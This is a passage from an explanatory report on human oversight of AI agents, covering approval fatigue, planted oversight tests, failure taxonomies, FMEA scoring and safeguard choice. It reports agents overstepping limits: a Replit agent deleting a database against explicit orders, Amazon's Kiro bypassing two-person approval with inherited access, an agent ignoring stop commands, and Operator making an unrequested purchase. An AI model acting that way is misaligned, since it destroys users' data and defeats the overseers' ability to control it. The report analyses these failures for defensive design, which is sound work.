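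| The same facts, with a sentence linking them to the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either of those designs.

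Better information also takes longer to read. A hundred requests a day would take about 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, compared with 27 minutes for short descriptions. People would probably start skimming long before the hundredth, so this design makes most sense when there are fewer requests. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real user would, which may have kept them alert.

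### Making mistakes reversible

Each approval matters less when users can undo an agent's changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds those changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can work without asking about each command, and the user can review all the changes at the end and discard them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the file system held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

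This moves the human check to the end of the task, but the check can still fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers reviewed finished code and missed most of the hidden faults. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a message or revealing a password, so Zhong and colleagues' system asks before an agent opens sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that every request should show whether the action can be reversed, and that irreversible actions should need extra confirmation. That would have singled out the warehouse worker's message to her employer.

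### Planted tests and rotation

Airports check their screeners by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether such tests also help people find real targets. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test images with a T, followed by feedback, helped people find more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

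The tests seem to work by making targets feel more common, and they mainly help with targets that look like the planted ones. When participants searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Planting obvious threats, such as a command to delete everything, may therefore do little to help people notice a harmless-looking file full of private data.

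The tests also add to the workload. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, one image in six was a test. At that rate, reviewers would get 200 fake requests for every 1,000 real ones. Fewer tests could still show how well people are reviewing, since Anthropic measured this with a single planted command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests as a sign that someone needs a break, but warn that employers could also use them for surveillance.

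Becker and colleagues list several simpler ways of making people look harder in visual search that failed to remove the rare-target effect, including forcing them to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. A timer on the "approve" button may therefore help less than a designer would hope, although approving a command is a different task from visual search.

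Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, moving people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They don't report trials of these measures with people who oversee agents. Rotation could help if the testers' decline from 17% to 5% was due to fatigue, but even the fresh testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands. Practice without AI addresses the loss of skill, and would also let an employer measure that loss by comparing how well people do the work alone from one year to the next.

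## How designers classify failures and choose safeguards

Many products combine several of the six forms, so an error in one feature can pass to the next. Suppose a phone company's software summarizes customer calls, recommends a next step and asks an employee to approve an email. A customer named Ruth says, "I'd like to cancel the landline, but not until my mother's emergency alarm has been moved off it." The summary leaves out the condition about the alarm, so the software recommends cancelling the line. The employee approves an email telling the network team to disconnect it on Friday, and the alarm stops working that day.

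The company's designers could use one of several published lists to look for such failures in advance. The lists sort failures differently, which affects what a designer will notice.

### Harms and risks

Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page of guidance for product teams, sorts harms into six categories. Four cover output that is inaccurate, incomplete, biased or unsafe. The other two are overreliance and a lack of transparency about the AI's role, sources or limits. The page lists remedies for each category, such as showing sources or adding friction before the user acts. In Microsoft's scoring, a product that does very badly at preventing overreliance fails whatever its overall score.

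A designer can apply this list quickly by looking at the output. Ruth's summary is plainly incomplete, but that label doesn't show where the problem started or who could have caught it. Microsoft also recommends a feedback menu with options such as "Incomplete output". The menu won't help here because the employee can't report an omission they don't know about.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, lists 12 risks of generative AI, ranging from help with chemical weapons to environmental damage. One risk, "human-AI configuration", covers people who treat a system as human, avoid it for no good reason, defer to it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. The guide tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses, so a company can see which risks nobody is working on.

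The category is too broad to suggest a particular design, because an employee who trusts a bad summary needs different help from a teenager who falls in love with a chatbot. In a footnote, NIST also suggests that organizations could group this risk under "misuse by humans". That label would be misleading for the phone company's employee, who acted sensibly on everything the screen showed.

### Interface patterns and moments of use

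Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 27 articles to look for harm in the interface itself and found four kinds of harmful design: established tricks known as dark patterns, humanlike cues, missing or misleading explanations, and designs so smooth that people act without thinking. In one study they reviewed, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history but stop the company from training on it had to find a request form hidden in a help page, and none of the participants managed to.

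The researchers also suggest that a small design choice could affect later recommendations. TikTok puts its "not interested" button behind another menu, so a teenager who sees a harmful video may watch it without pressing the button. The recommender would then count the viewing time as interest and show more similar videos. This is a hypothesis for others to test. Only about a quarter of the reviewed articles discussed long-term effects, mostly in passing.

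This approach would draw attention to the phone company's approval button, which is easy to press without thinking. It probably wouldn't reveal the missing condition, because a well-designed screen can still show an incomplete summary. The researchers searched for terms such as "dark pattern" and "deceptive design", so their review was more likely to find designs that steer people than honest mistakes.

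*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines, grouped by whether they apply at the start, during the interaction, when the system is wrong, or over time. One guideline is to make it easy to correct the system. The researchers then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples in 20 popular products. The practitioners found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. Products often failed to explain why the system had done something.

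These guidelines make a designer plan for what happens after an error, but they work less well for slow failures. Some of the practitioners found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product adapted cautiously over time. The guidelines are also dated. The researchers considered separate rules about telling users when to take control and falling back to a human, but found few examples in products at the time and merged both into a broader guideline about limiting the service when the system is unsure. An agent that can delete files should have a separate rule for when to return control to a person.

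Engineers looking for a technical cause need a different kind of list. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts 15 failures by how the system behaves, such as choosing the wrong tool or behaving differently after a version update. This helps with repairs, but the same fault can be trivial in one product and dangerous in another.

Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of Google's design guidebook, focuses more on who notices an error. It uses the term "background errors" for mistakes that neither the user nor the system detects, such as Ruth's missing condition before the alarm stops working. Because users won't report these errors, it recommends a separate testing process to find them.

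### What 695 incidents show

Most of these lists draw on published research, product reviews or expert judgement, but Wang and colleagues started with failures that had already happened. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, which summarize cases and link to press reports. They picked 950 candidates from 3,754 records and checked each against its sources. They kept 695 in which an agent in real use had failed the people who used or encountered it. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots.

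Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, chosen at random, and grouped similar descriptions. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes in three stages adapted from Amershi and colleagues' four moments. They also recorded the agent's autonomy, which was low if the user took part in everything the agent contributed and high if the agent led the work while the user only delegated it, approved proposals or watched.

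| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | They can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
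| During interaction | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more than they asked | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects something else | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The error is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
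| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and it doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
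| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | People rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 | 5 |

An incident could involve several modes, so the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

To check their coding, the two researchers separately classified 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a simpler version of the measure used for essay marks. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear role, and was 0.95 for autonomy. These scores are high, but the two researchers had developed the definitions themselves, so outsiders might agree less.

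All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, though often in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure might be a false statement that someone reads and believes. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error can spread through other systems. A coding agent from Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 released apps contained the flaw.

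This suggests that giving an agent less autonomy changes how it fails without ruling out any type of failure. But the result partly reflects how the researchers built the list. About two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and a list developed only from highly autonomous agents might have had different categories. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some differences may come from newer products rather than from autonomy.

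The counts don't show how often each failure happens. Nobody knows how many times people used these agents without trouble, and journalists favour severe cases and well-known products. The counts also leave out failures that nobody has detected. Ruth's case would appear only if someone traced the dead alarm to a summary and a reporter covered it.

The search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 in all. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the list of modes seems more reliable than the counts.

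### What a person could know, stop and undo

In three of the incidents, people had very different options. In a two-hour conversation in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, although he kept asking it to go back to searching the web. He could read every message and close the window.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database. The business's founder had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, and he found out after the data was gone.

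In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug when it deleted and recreated part of a live system. This took an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Such changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had inherited an engineer's access and could bypass that rule. The customers who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, so they could not see what it was doing or stop it.

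These cases involve different models and tasks, so they can't show how much of the difference came from how each company deployed its system. Wang and colleagues propose testing this directly by keeping the model and task the same, changing the deployment, and checking what the user could see, stop and undo.

In another of their incidents, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Such a test might find that the same model could only have given him a list if it had no ability to buy anything. Removing that ability would have prevented the purchase without making the model more capable.

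A limit works better if the agent can't ignore it. The founder's ban in the Replit case was an instruction in the conversation, and the agent didn't follow it. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the database, it couldn't have done so even when it ignored the instruction.

A stop button needs the same independence. One user watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

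Designers need to build in a way to undo actions before anything goes wrong. Another coding agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to react and left nothing to restore from.

### Following the dropped condition

Even with lists of past failures, the phone company still has to work out how its own product could fail. One method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the aerospace and car industries have used widely and hospitals adopted in the 1990s. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that FMEA works forward from the failure of one part to its effects on the whole system. A team with varied expertise maps the process, lists what could go wrong at each step, scores each failure, and decides what to change.

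*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends examining each point where information passes between people and AI. It suggests tracing each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, and checking whether later steps reduce the error or make it worse.

In Ruth's case, none of the later steps reduces it:

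| Step | What it receives | What it produces | Could it catch the omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The whole call | "Customer wants to cancel landline." | Yes, but this is where the error occurs |
| Recommendation | The summary | "Cancel the line on Friday." | No, because cancelling fits the summary |
| Email draft | The summary and the recommendation | A request to the network team | No |
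| Approval | The summary and the draft | A click on "approve" | No, because the employee didn't hear the call |

The employee sees a summary, a recommendation and an email that all depend on the same incomplete sentence. Because the three agree, the employee can mistake their agreement for confirmation. Even a rested employee who reads every word will approve the email, so reducing approval fatigue wouldn't help.

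A company can underestimate this risk if it treats each step as an independent check. Suppose the summary drops a condition in five of every 1,000 calls. If the recommender and the employee both had the full transcript, and each independently failed to notice one in five of these omissions, only 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 errors per 1,000 calls would get through. Because both have only the summary, all five get through, which is 25 times as many.

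Doctors who use AI to write up their own consultations can fill gaps in its summaries because, unlike the phone company's employee, they took part in the conversation. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, several family doctors reported that the AI's summaries occasionally left out essential information or risk factors, and tended to be worse for phone calls. The doctors had to review and adjust nearly every summary.

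### Scoring the failures

FMEA teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. On the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a severity of 4 is "minor" and 9 is "serious", while a detection score of 9 means only a remote chance of noticing the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

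The phone company might score three of its failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary drops a condition that protects someone's safety | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| The software recommends a more expensive plan than the customer needs | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| The email gives a different date from the summary | 6 | 4 | 3 | 72 |

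Designers can use the scores to find where a design change could help. If the screen displayed the part of the transcript where Ruth asked to cancel, the employee might easily see the condition. The detection score could then fall from 9 to 4, and the product from 243 to 108.

But the ranking is hard to defend because it puts an overpriced phone plan ahead of a dead emergency alarm. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* notes a common criticism that the formula treats all three factors as equally important. A high occurrence score can therefore offset a low severity score.

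Multiplying the scores also has no clear mathematical meaning, because they are ranks, which give an order but not the distance between values. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Small differences in judgement can therefore change the order. If the team had given the expensive plan a severity of 3 instead of 4, its product would have fallen by 64 points to 192, below the alarm's. Taking one point off the alarm's severity would have lowered its product by only 27.

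Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) also point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and that 24 combinations give a product of 72. The wrong date in the email scores 72, but so would a failure with scores of 9 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which could be a rare disaster that is very hard to detect in advance.

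Teams using the method can also leave failures off the list they score. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that used it to examine how staff gave patients two antibiotics. The teams mapped the process accurately, but nine of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records were of types they hadn't listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The sample is small, but it suggests that people may think of wrong actions more readily than missing ones when they imagine what could go wrong. A team examining an AI product should therefore ask what could be missing at every step.

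Shebl and colleagues still found FMEA useful for helping a team understand a process. A company can map the process without multiplying the three scores together. For example, it can rank failures by severity first, then use the likelihood and detectability scores to order those that are equally severe.

Better still, the phone company can measure how often each step fails. It could record test calls that contain a condition, run each one through the summarizer several times and count how many summaries keep the condition. It could then show employees some of the bad summaries and count how many they catch.

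These rates can be multiplied, unlike ranks. Suppose 10% of cancellation calls include a condition, the summary omits the condition in 5% of those calls, and employees catch none of the omissions. Five lines will then be wrongly disconnected for every 1,000 calls (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). If showing the transcript helps employees catch 60% of the errors, the number falls to two.

### Matching safeguards to failures

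Wang and colleagues warn against relying on any one of four common safeguards: less autonomy, an approval step, tests of the model, and a long record without accidents. Each can fail. Amazon's two-person approval rule, for example, didn't stop its Kiro agent, because the agent had inherited the engineer's access. After months of using Tesla's Autopilot without trouble, one driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip.

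Designers choose safeguards based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who can notice it in time. Google PAIR counts decisions about health, safety and money as high stakes, and warns that users who are novices or short of time or attention are more likely to miss errors.

Wrongly disconnecting an alarm line is a high-stakes error. The company can reconnect the line, but that won't help if Ruth's mother falls in the meantime. The employee can't tell from the summary alone that something is missing, so a disclaimer or a delay on the approval button would achieve little.

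One option is to give the employee the missing information. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that medical summaries identify their sources, separate recorded facts from the AI's interpretation, and let staff verify high-risk items. The phone company could add a required field for conditions, with a link to the part of the call where they were discussed. But the model might wrongly write "none", and the employee might not follow the link.

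Ruth is the person best able to catch the error. Before disconnecting the line, the company could message her to ask, "Does anything else use this line, such as an alarm?" and wait for her answer. A specific question is better than a general request to confirm the order, which she might approve without thinking. Asking it could also protect customers who never mentioned an alarm during the call.

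The table applies the same reasoning to other failures. The results come from experiments with different tasks and people, so they show why a safeguard might suit a situation, but they don't show which safeguard works best.

| Stakes | Can anyone undo the effect? | Who can notice the error? | Suitable safeguard | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | The user, at a glance | Act without asking and offer an undo button | Claude Code users approved more than nine in ten permission requests, so adding more may achieve little |
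| Moderate | Yes, until the user acts on the output | The user, if checking is quick | Show the source next to the claim | People relied less on wrong answers that cited sources |
| High | Yes, for a while | Someone who reviews the finished work | Hold all changes until that person accepts them | With a file system that held changes, agents reversed the damage in 8 of 11 harmful tasks and left the rest for the user to review |
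| High | No | An approver who has the relevant facts | Ask rarely, and show what the action will do | People approved 24% of unsafe actions when requests explained the effect, compared with 55% when they saw only a short description |
| High | No | Only the customer, patient or user | Ask that person a specific question before acting or advising | When researchers told chatbots to start with key questions, the number of first replies with premature home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none |
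| High | No | Nobody in time | Block the action or remove the system's access | Only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command |
| Any | Varies | Nobody who sees a single output | Compare many outputs, or test people without the tool | Changing only the gender in care notes exposed bias in summaries, and exams without AI exposed lost learning |
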